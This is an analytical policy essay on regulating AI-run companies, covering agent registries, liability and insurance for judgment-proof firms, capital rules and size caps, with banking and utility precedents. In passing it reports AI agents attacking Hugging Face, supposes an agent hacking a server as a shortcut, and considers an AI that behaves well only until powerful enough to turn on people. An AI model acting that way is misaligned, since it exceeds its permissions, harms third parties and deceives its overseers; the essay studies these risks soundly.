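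The argument requires an agent to notice a loss and change course, but not to have feelings. Hadfield and Koh report mixed evidence. Some experiments found that language models choose as consistently as the rational agents in economics textbooks, but others cast doubt on whether their preferences are stable. In tests published in 2025, most models did barely better than guessing at profit-maximisation problems. As agents become better at business, as Claudius did, legal penalties may work better on them.

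People would also start to worry at that point about some agents outgrowing the rest. Arbel and colleagues rely on selection among A-corps to produce orderly agents, and the survivors would be those that guard and increase their resources. Hendrycks fears selection for much the same reason. An A-corp that never breaks the law could still grow without limit because, as Arbel and colleagues observe, its owner might prefer to leave money with a manager that is doing well.

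They reply that the gains from automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly a few AI developers. Governments could tax a registered A-corp and redistribute the proceeds. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, or require licences that tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness.

They mention this last idea only in passing, but it comes closest to a direct limit on growth. Suppose a regulator lets an A-corp hold up to $1 million in assets at first and doubles the limit after each year without a serious violation. The limit reaches $1 billion after ten years and $1 trillion after twenty. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the growth gap d cannot exceed about 0.66. A firm that began with a billionth of the economy's resources would then need at least 31 years to reach half. If the limit rises by only 20% a year, d stays below about 0.15 and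 the firm would need more than 130 years.

A good record is weak evidence that an agent will keep behaving well as it grows, because it might behave well only while it is small. Arbel and colleagues accept that an AI might wait until it was powerful before turning on people, though they expect other A-corps that benefit from the legal order to help stop it. It is also unclear whether an A-corp's record should still count after it replaces its model. Resetting the limit after every major update, as the certificates of Hsu and colleagues might suggest, would punish firms for installing safer models, but carrying the record over would give an untested model a limit based on another model's behavior.

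An owner might also escape the limit by forming many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and the inconvenience of running so many companies to discourage this.

### What the law requires so far

Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the United States had no federal law on AI identity. They also point out that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. American bank regulators issued guidance on managing model risk that month but excluded agentic AI from it, according to Hsu and colleagues.

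The closest thing to an American registry of agents is a bill, the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would let users of large online platforms appoint an agent to manage their purchases, posts and account settings. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, keep records that the user can inspect, and get specific consent before its agent passed authority to another agent, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

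The bill covers only some agents, and mainly through the companies that supply them. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of software sellers that would help people establish who owns an agent. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* presents the draft as consumer protection for online commerce. An agent that manages a warehouse and bargains with its suppliers seems to fall outside the bill.

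New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers of the most capable models, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must register through a state portal by that date, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar California law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and Illinois will add a requirement for independent audits in 2027. None of these laws requires anyone to list the agents that run on a developer's models.

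The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It has also published a concept paper on agent identity, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the paper contains no guidance on implementation. Warner's bill would direct NIST to write technical standards for consumer agents, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

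| Measure | Whom it covers | Registers agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Providers of consumer agents on large platforms | Partly, through their providers | Introduced July 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | No | In force from January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | No | In force |
| NIST agent standards | Anyone who chooses to follow them | No, but could supply the technical method | Early work |

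An AI-run retailer with $10 billion in sales would not have to register under any of these measures if it rented its model and sold no agents to consumers.

### How well the banking model works

The long record of the rules for banks is not encouraging. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether people could form shell companies (companies with no business of their own) without revealing who they were. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards required these firms to collect proof of identity.

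The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from a supposed consultant in a country with little corruption. In others, the consultant worked on government contracts in a corrupt country, or worked for charities in a way that suggested terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain complied less often than firms in tax havens. A reminder of the rules made no difference, and an offer of extra money made firms less likely to insist on certified documents. The hint of terrorism deterred many firms. The researchers never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later, and many countries have tightened their rules since.

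The experiment bears directly on the A-corp because the registry would also depend on someone checking the human owner at the start. A computer can confirm that a key belongs to a certain A-corp, but not that the named owner is the real one. Governments can also lose interest. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Registers also tend to fill up with uninformative entries. Gong reports that many of the agents listed in an early blockchain-based registry were placeholders.

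Estimates of how much criminal money the authorities recover are even worse. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, estimated that they seized or froze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money laundered through the financial system. Europol (2016), in *Does Crime Still Pay?*, estimated that EU countries froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the sums recovered.

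Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so these percentages are rough. Seizure is also only one aim of the rules, which give investigators evidence and may deter some crimes. But given these figures, know-your-agent rules seem unlikely to find every agent whose owner wants to hide it.

Identification is more likely to work on a single large firm than on small agents. A money launderer can succeed with modest sums while looking like an ordinary customer, but an AI-run firm that held 1% of the economy would need warehouses, electricity, employees and enormous computing power, and its suppliers would notice. Its owner might still conceal its size by dividing it into thousands of apparently separate companies.

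### Privacy and barriers to entry

A registry of agents could end up recording what people do with them. A signed record of every action might show that someone booked a medical test or donated to a political party, which would interest insurers, employers and governments. Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent's credentials need not reveal the principal to the other party. Similarly, a shop can check that a credit card is valid while the bank keeps the customer's details, which investigators can obtain by legal process. This protects people from shops better than from governments or data thieves, since someone still holds the link between the agent and its owner. Gong mentions cryptographic proofs that could show an action complied with a policy without disclosing the policy, but regards them as a specialised technique for now.

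Identification also costs money, and much of the cost is the same for small and large firms. If registration and audits cost $10,000 a year, they would consume a tenth of the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave Luna to open its shop, but a tiny share of a large chain's budget. Banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer businesses and charities because checking them cost more than the accounts earned, and suppliers might refuse small AI-run firms for the same reason. Incumbents would then face fewer challengers, which would weaken the competition that the case for relying on merger control depends on.

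Warner's bill is a partial reply, because it uses registration to open markets. According to FindKnowDo, the draft would require a large platform to admit competing agents on fair terms, and the platform could block an agent only if it was unregistered, had repeatedly enabled malicious activity or had lost its user's consent. A small provider in a dispute like Perplexity's with Amazon might gladly register to get that access.

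Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as New York does with its $500 million revenue threshold. This spares start-ups the expense, but a licensing authority would have no record to judge a firm by when it crossed the threshold. A firm with $100,000 in revenue that grew about 7.4-fold a year, as in the d = 2 case, would reach the threshold in a little over four years.

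## The view that agents should post capital or carry insurance

With a good registry, a victim could find out which company answers for an agent, but that is little help if the company has no money. An AI-run firm may own only some stock, a lease and a bank balance, and limited liability normally protects its owners' other property. Some economists and insurers therefore want firms to post a bond, hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance before their agents act. They expect firms with more to lose to tolerate less recklessness from their agents. Banks already face a related rule, the capital requirement, which also affects how fast they can grow.

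### Why lawsuits do not deter a firm with little to lose

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), in which he points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

Suppose an AI-run firm has $1 million. Its managing agent finds a deal that brings in $2 million at once but has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage, perhaps because it involves installing badly tested software in other companies' systems. The expected harm is $10 million, five times the gain, so the firm should turn the deal down. But the firm can lose at most $3 million, its original $1 million plus the gain. Its expected loss is therefore $0.3 million, which leaves an expected profit of $1.7 million. If the owner withdraws the gain before anyone sues, the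 expected loss falls to $0.1 million. An agent that simply maximized its owner's expected profit would accept the deal, even if it had none of the selfishness Hendrycks describes.

The firm will also take too little care. Suppose a $500,000 review would cut the chance of damage from 10% to 1%. With the review, the deal would be worth doing, since the $2 million gain exceeds the $1 million of expected harm plus the cost of the review. But the firm skips the review, because it reduces the firm's own expected loss by less than $300,000, even though it reduces the total expected harm by $9 million.

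Such a firm is also unlikely to insure itself. If Shavell's person with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that when care affects the size of an accident rather than its likelihood, the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity. An agent that has already started to do damage is a similar case. Once the damage passes $3 million, the firm in the example gains nothing by stopping the agent before the total reaches $100 million.

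### How bonds, minimum assets and compulsory cover change the choice

The deal stops being profitable on average once the firm has more than $20 million at stake, because a 10% chance of losing $20 million cancels the $2 million gain. This threshold is far below the $100 million of possible damage.

To post a **bond**, the firm deposits money with a third party, who pays victims out of it. A bond of more than $20 million would make the deal unattractive even if the owner withdrew every other dollar. A firm with $1 million could not post that bond itself. A bonding company might post it for a fee, but it would have to judge the risk, much as an insurer does.

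Under a **minimum-assets rule**, a firm must own, say, $20 million before its agents may make such deals. This shuts out the firm with $1 million. A firm with $20 million may take part, but it declines because the $2 million gain would leave it with $22 million at stake and an expected loss of $2.2 million. The rule also shuts out low-risk firms. If another small firm's deal offers the same gain with only a 0.1% chance of the same damage, its expected harm is $100,000, but the rule still forbids it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proved that for this reason the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. Lowering it slightly from that level allows some worthwhile activity and barely weakens incentives.

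Compulsory insurance can distinguish between the two deals. An insurer that knows the risks would charge at least $10 million to cover the reckless deal for the full $100 million, and about $100,000 to cover the safe one. The reckless firm would also have a reason to do the review, which would cut its premium from $10 million to $1 million. The firm could not pay for both the review and the premium out of its $1 million, but Shavell notes that firms, unlike many private individuals, can often borrow against expected earnings.

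The outcome changes if the insurer cannot tell the deals apart. If it charges everyone $1 million, the reckless firm goes ahead, keeps $1 million and has no reason to pay for the review, since its premium is the same either way. The victims get their money, but the accident is more likely than if the firm had its own assets at risk. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard, and fear of it is apparently why the Soviet Union banned liability insurance.

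| Rule for a firm with $1 million | Reckless deal (10% chance of harm) | Safe deal (0.1% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| $20 million in assets | Barred | Barred |
| Full cover, insurer can judge the risk | Drops the deal, as the premium is $10 million | Goes ahead for $100,000 |
| Full cover, same $1 million premium for all | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, overpaying |

Shavell's model therefore supports compulsory insurance where insurers can observe how much care firms take. Where they cannot, the model has no general result, and a minimum asset requirement may work better because it does not weaken the incentive to take care among the firms it admits. Either rule is less necessary when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, who can consider the risk before they buy. Customers of Andon Market, for example, can decide whether to trust an AI shopkeeper, but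 a company whose server the shopkeeper breaks into has no such choice.

### Can insurers judge the risk of an agent?

Insurers already carry much of this risk without having priced it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of insurers, universities and AI developers, describes most of today's exposure as "silent" cover. If a cyber or professional liability policy neither mentions nor excludes AI agents, the insurer may have to pay when an agent deletes a client's records. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

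Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in liability policies in January 2026. Some insurers offer explicit cover for agents, but Trout and colleagues describe the terms as early and inconsistent. They think cover for a single business could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry first builds shared incident data, standards and risk models. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast. Even if the forecast is right, a law requiring every AI-run firm to hold a $100 million policy today could in effect ban most of them.

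Past claims are the usual basis for pricing, and there are hardly any. Car insurers can look back over millions of accidents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that no closed claim histories exist for AI agents. They propose to price each job from the agent's own log instead:

1. A program sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, paying and deleting.
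2. It scores each action, chiefly on whether anyone could undo it and how much else it could affect.
3. It combines the scores with what the customer stands to lose, and with the terms of the policy, to estimate the expected claim.

In a simulated portfolio, this method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job, compared with charging one price for each AI product. The "true" losses in that test came from the researchers' own rules, so the result mainly shows that logs are informative if those rules are roughly right. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting estimates. In 1,000 real records of coding agents, stepping in before costly actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. This result is a better reason for interest because it concerns preventing harm as well as pricing it.

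The method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself, because its jobs are too varied to compare. An agent that bargains with suppliers, hires staff, signs leases and writes its own software is close to general-purpose. Insurers might have to cover an AI-run firm one function at a time, and would then miss harm caused by interactions between those functions.

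Insurers could instead set premiums by measuring the agent's character. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest probing a model's internal activity for how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works and how stubbornly it pursues a goal. Regulators would require a minimum of cover, and insurers would charge more for agents that scored highly and worked in sensitive fields. Of the insurance proposals, this one comes closest to the selection argument, because it raises premiums for the persistence that might make an agent accumulate without end. Boddy and Joseph describe it as a hypothesis and report no tests. Buyers may also value that persistence, because a shop owner wants an agent that does not give up when a delivery fails.

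### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when policyholders' losses are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI-run shops, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects $10 million of claims a year, and if the shops fail independently, claims will rarely exceed $20 million. If instead all the shops run on one model, and the claims come from a single flaw that hits them all in one year out of a hundred, the average is still $10 million a year. But the insurer owes nothing in 99 of those years and $1 billion in the other.

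Selling more policies does not help. Xu and colleagues show that, when a common failure has probability q, the variance of the average claim settles at

q(1 − q) × (average claim in a failure year − average claim in a normal year)²

however many customers the insurer has. In the example this gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy, ten times the expected claim. Were the failures independent, 1,000 policies would bring the figure down to about $3,100.

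The example exaggerates, since not every shop would fail at once, but Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at a provider that supplies many policyholders. This makes sense for insurers, but it is a problem for anyone relying on compulsory cover, because the policies would exclude the kind of accident that would bankrupt a thousand small firms at once.

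In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes moving the duty to insure against such catastrophes up to model developers. He argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs the moral hazard that cover creates. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He sees the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where customers do little to discipline firms and founders tend to be overconfident.

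His preferred law would require a few major developers to carry insurance only against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to keep customers. The law would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the risk would stay with that company.

The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private liability cover, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. The operators also own a mutual that insures damage to their own plants. Each operator therefore stands to lose money if another runs its reactors carelessly. The Act limits the industry's liability to the pooled total and leaves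 further compensation to Congress, so the judgment-proof problem remains for the worst accidents.

The nuclear precedent suits AI developers better than AI-run firms. The United States has fewer than a hundred large commercial reactors, each with a licence and a fixed address, and their operators can inspect one another. Nobody could run such a mutual insurer for a hundred thousand shops whose agents change models every few months. Developers might be able to run one, although joint safety standards would again bring them close to the antitrust problem that the September lawsuit raised.

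Some losses would be too large even for a mutual insurer to cover. Trout and colleagues note that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 froze construction projects and grounded aircraft, and they want catastrophe bonds and government backstops set up in advance. A public backstop would keep businesses open, but it would also cap what the insured firms could lose.

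### Who owes the money in the first place

A bond or policy pays out only if someone is liable. Existing American law covers much of what agents do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey, explains that the law treats a computer program as the tool of whoever uses it, and that an order placed by software can bind a company even if no human reviewed it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour what its website chatbot had told a customer. Liability for hacking is less clear, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute, generally requires intent or knowledge, and a company may have had neither when its agent broke into a server as a short cut.

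Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close this gap on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the liability would be both criminal and civil. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would work in three ways:

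- An operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- A developer would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards, if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop operators and developers from committing such offences.

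Shavell's analysis suggests that the bill would have some effect even on companies that could not pay. The developer's duty resembles a negligence rule, under which a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. This gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because under strict liability the company must pay for any harm it causes, and care only makes a payout less likely. Prison, which Murphy mentioned in his statement, also deters people who have no money to lose. But the bill would not require anyone to hold assets or insurance, and it covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an AI-run firm that ruined its suppliers by breaking contracts.

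Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin earlier proposed a related bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue AI companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat put forward another draft, which would make it easier to claim damages from developers. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms while a Republican remained in the White House. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), this makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

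Meanwhile, contracts are shifting the cost of AI mistakes onto customers. Dickinson Wright found that the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning knock-on losses such as a week's missed sales. Some American banks similarly place responsibility on customers who give outside agents access to their accounts. When a senator pressed a Treasury nominee on who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer, the nominee declined to take a position, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

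A contract that makes a shop cover a developer's liability for an AI agent does not bind a stranger whom the agent injures, and the stranger may still be able to sue the developer. Between the two companies, though, the contract puts the loss on the one less able to bear it. If the developer is liable for $10 million and the shop has $60,000 left in the bank, the shop's promise is worth at most $60,000.

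Whether the developer or the shop using the agent should pay depends on who could have prevented the harm. Shavell favours extending liability to a third party to the extent that it has assets at stake and can control the injurer's behaviour. The developer can retrain the model and cut off a customer, while the shop decides which passwords and spending limits to give the agent. Making either one liable for all the harm would weaken the other's incentive to be careful.

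Heavier liability also leads owners to move their assets out of reach. When it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would effectively remove dollar limits on liability for spills, shipping companies and cargo owners immediately began looking for ways to reduce their exposure. A bond is harder to avoid than a lawsuit because the firm hands over the money before anything goes wrong.

### Whether capital rules slow growth

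Bank capital rules address the same problem of owners with too little at stake. A bank lends mostly borrowed money, so its shareholders keep the profits of a risky loan and pass the worst of the losses to depositors or the state. The Basel III standards, which banking supervisors agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, require a bank to have capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. At least 4.5 points of the 8%, and the whole buffer, must be common equity, the owners' own money. The largest international banks must add a surcharge of 1% to 3.5%, which rises with their size and their connections to the rest of the financial system.

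The surcharge makes this the nearest thing in existing law to a requirement that tightens as a firm grows. Its effect on growth follows from a simplified balance sheet. Let a firm hold assets A, earn a return R on them after running costs, and borrow at interest rate i. If its owners fund a share k of the assets, its equity is kA and its debt is (1 − k)A. In a year it earns RA and pays i(1 − k)A in interest. If it reinvests everything that is left and keeps k constant, its equity and its assets both grow at the rate

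[R − i(1 − k)] / k

With R = 8% and i = 5%, a firm with a capital ratio of 8% grows by (8 − 4.6)/0.08 = 42.5% a year. The last column below uses that rate in the formula for a firm's share of the economy, assuming everything else grows by 3% a year.

| Capital ratio k | Yearly growth | Years from a 0.1% share to half |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 42.5% | 21 |
| 11.5% (8% plus the top surcharge) | 31.1% | 29 |
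| 20% | 20% | 45 |
| 100% (no debt) | 8% | 146 |

Real banks earn much thinner margins, and no firm could keep such returns while it grew to half the economy. Even so, a higher capital ratio greatly slows a firm that grows on borrowed money, and the top Basel surcharge alone would add about eight years to the time it takes to reach that size.

But no capital ratio can reduce growth below R, because a firm with no debt funds all its assets with its own capital and so meets any requirement. An AI-run firm with the 70% return on capital needed to gain on the rest at d = 0.5 would grow by 70% a year without borrowing. If it could borrow four-fifths of its funds at 5%, it would grow by 330%. A capital rule would therefore remove a lot of extra growth, but a firm earning 70% on its own capital has little need to borrow. Alphabet and Meta grew for years with very little debt, though human-run companies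 are only a proxy. A firm can also sell new shares, which count towards its capital.

Bonds and insurance affect growth differently. A bond ties up the firm's own money, usually in safe assets that earn little, so it can slow even a firm that has never borrowed. If the firm with the 70% return had to lock away half its equity at 3%, its growth would fall to 36.5% a year, and it would take about 25 years instead of 14 to go from 0.1% of the economy to half. To have this effect, a regulator would have to demand a bond that rose in step with the business, however safe the business was, and would then be using the bond to limit size rather than to cover harm.

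Insurance slows a firm only through the cost of the premium, which is small for a careful agent. Insurance may well speed up the growth of AI-run firms as a group. Trout and colleagues present it as a way to give businesses the confidence to use agents, and cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption for fear of errors.

Richer firms still have an advantage. A firm with $1 million cannot meet a $20 million requirement, which amounts to 0.2% of the assets of a firm with $10 billion. Shavell explains that compulsory insurance usually exempts firms with enough assets of their own. The largest AI-run firms could therefore escape the insurers' scrutiny that smaller ones had to accept. Trout's bar on captives would prevent a version of this among developers, and legislators could extend the idea by requiring every AI-run firm above a certain size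 to buy insurance from an outside company. Insurers would then monitor the largest firms, but the rule would not reduce those firms' size.

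## The view that size should be capped and businesses kept apart

Capital and insurance rules let a careful, profitable firm grow as large as it likes. Supporters of bright-line rules want the law to limit growth directly, however well a firm behaves. They would either set a size cap (a legal ceiling on a firm's assets, market share or other measure of scale) or require structural separation, which bars one firm from operating in two specified lines of business.

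Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, are concerned with more than prices. They argue that a few dominant AI companies would gain outsized influence over public debate and politics, since large firms lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on their own industry. A conglomerate with 1% of each of a thousand markets could have the same political influence, yet it would face little scrutiny under merger control.

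### Why they prefer a line to a lawsuit

Size alone is not illegal under American competition law. A firm commits monopolisation only if it gains or keeps monopoly power by exclusionary conduct, so an enforcer has to prove what the firm did and often why. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft comes to dominate cloud computing and stops renting computing power to rival AI developers. If Microsoft kept supplying one favoured partner and left profitable capacity idle, the rivals would have an easy case. If it used the capacity to make its own model much better, they would lose. But if its model improved only slightly, the enforcer would have to show that the improvement was a pretext, and some courts accept any conceivable business reason as a defence.

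Narechania and Sitaraman describe other obstacles. A plaintiff who accuses a firm of selling below cost to drive out rivals must also show that the firm could later recoup its losses. Enforcers have to sue one company at a time, before judges with little technical expertise. Competitors may hold back from suing because they rent computing power from the defendant. Meanwhile, customers become locked in. The FTC's case against Meta took almost five years to reach a judgment, and in that time a firm gaining on the economy at d = 0.5 would multiply its odds about twelvefold.

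A separation rule is easier to apply because a company breaks it by running the forbidden business, and nobody has to establish the company's motives or wait for harm. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider a milder rule second best. It would let a cloud company sell its own AI products if it treated rivals equally, but a regulator would have to audit prices and service to enforce it.

They also reject the objection that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. They think the four layers of the industry (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) are stable enough to regulate even though individual products change, and that delay gives companies time to gain the political power to block regulation.

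All this supports separation better than it supports a cap. It is usually obvious whether a company rents out computing power, but its size depends on what the law counts.

### Proposals to separate AI companies

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so that cloud companies would sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity. They would leave chips and cloud computing together for now, because combining them may have benefits. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests going further, for example by barring chip designers from investing in AI developers and keeping model developers out of other AI markets.

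US Senator Bernie Sanders told Axios (2025) that the government should break up OpenAI. The company replied that it had grown because people find its products useful, according to Futurism's *Tax the Robots*. In June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill is mainly a tax that companies would pay in shares, but its fourth section requires structural separation. A company would have 90 days to leave every other business once its yearly receipts from AI passed $200 million. It could not own, lend to or form joint ventures with companies outside AI, or share directors with them. The FTC would enforce the rule. The bill had no cosponsors soon after its introduction, according to Columbia Gorge News.

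Such a rule would stop a developer from using its best model to run its own firms in other industries. Under the Sanders bill, Anthropic could sell Claude to a retailer but could not own a chain of shops. The bill would do little about AI-run firms that rent their models. It covers data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. A retailer run by agents on a rented model would normally fall outside these categories, so the bill would not limit its size or the number of other businesses it could enter.

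None of these proposals would cap size. Evidence about caps, and about how long separations last, has to come from older laws on human-run companies.

### What happened to earlier limits

| Limit | Measure | Whom it bound | Does it limit organic growth? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit cap (Riegle-Neal Act, 1994) | 10% of US bank deposits | Banks buying a bank in another state | No | In force |
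| Liabilities cap (Dodd-Frank Act, section 622, 2010) | 10% of financial companies' liabilities | Companies that own insured banks, and a few others | No | In force |
| Wells Fargo asset cap (2018) | The bank's total assets at the end of 2017 | One bank | Yes | Lifted in 2025 |
| Glass-Steagall separation (1933) | Type of business | Commercial banks and securities firms | Only into the other business | Weakened from 1987, largely repealed in 1999 |
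| Public Utility Holding Company Act (1935) | Territory and layers of ownership | Owners of electricity and gas utilities | Only beyond one connected system | Repealed in 2005 |
| Railway commodities clause (1906) | Ownership of the goods carried | Railways | Only into the other business | Narrowed from 1909, repealed in 1995 |

The Riegle-Neal Act let banks expand across state lines but barred them from buying a bank in another state if the purchase would leave them with more than 10% of the country's deposits. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, found in its *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011) that the cap did not constrain any bank at first. Acquisitions then brought three banks up to the limit, and Bank of America exceeded it by buying institutions that the cap did not cover.

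The three largest banks, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, have each held more than 10% of US deposits since 2014, according to Fortune (2023). This is legal because a bank may attract as many new deposits as it can. In May 2023 JPMorgan bought another large bank, First Republic, under an exemption for failing banks. The purchase revived calls from both parties to tighten the cap, according to *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023).

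The 1994 Act also capped any bank's share of deposits within a state at 30%, but let each state change or abolish that limit. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local business, counted more than 15 states that abolished it within ten years, often at the request of bank lobbyists and with little press coverage.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a limit, section 622, that counts almost all of a company's debts. This partly fixed a weakness of the deposit cap, which gave banks a reason to replace deposits with less stable borrowing. But like the deposit cap, section 622 restricts only acquisitions. The Council expected it to affect at most four companies in the near term, since no others held even 5% of the total. The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), which put the section into effect, allows exceptions for failing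 banks and for deals that add no more than $100 million in liabilities over twelve months. Insurers and stockbrokers that own no bank are generally exempt.

Only one of these precedents, the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo, stopped a large company from growing on its own. In February 2018, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, the Fed barred it from exceeding its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its controls. By the time the cap was lifted in June 2025, JPMorgan's assets had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's had stayed roughly the same.

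The Federal Reserve could enforce the cap on Wells Fargo because it already supervised the bank and received regular reports of its assets. No agency has similar access to an AI-run retailer. The cap was also a penalty on one company in disgrace, so it is weak evidence that a general ceiling would survive lobbying. The Federal Reserve loosened even this cap in 2020 so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Together with the First Republic deal, this suggests that officials will relax a size limit when a crisis makes a large firm useful.

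The cap on Wells Fargo did not hold down its owners' wealth. The bank kept earning profits and spent billions of dollars buying back its shares. If an AI-run firm earned 70% a year on its capital and reached a cap, it would have to pay out its profits, and its owner could put the money into a second AI-run firm. A cap would limit the concentration of wealth only if it applied to everything one owner controls.

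The Glass-Steagall provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 gave firms a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities, that is, selling new shares and bonds to investors. J.P. Morgan & Co. chose deposits, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The provisions also barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in underwriting. In 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from underwriting without being principally engaged in it. This turned a rule about types of business into a percentage limit, which the Fed could raise without new legislation. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, and Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999.

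By 1932, eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of America's investor-owned electricity business, often through several layers of subsidiaries. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 generally limited each group to one connected utility system and related businesses, with no more than two layers of holding companies above the utilities. The Act reshaped an industry that had already grown, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. This took about two decades, partly because the companies fought the Act up to the Supreme Court, which upheld its main provisions in 1946. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Supporters of repeal argued that it discouraged investment and that other regulators could protect customers.

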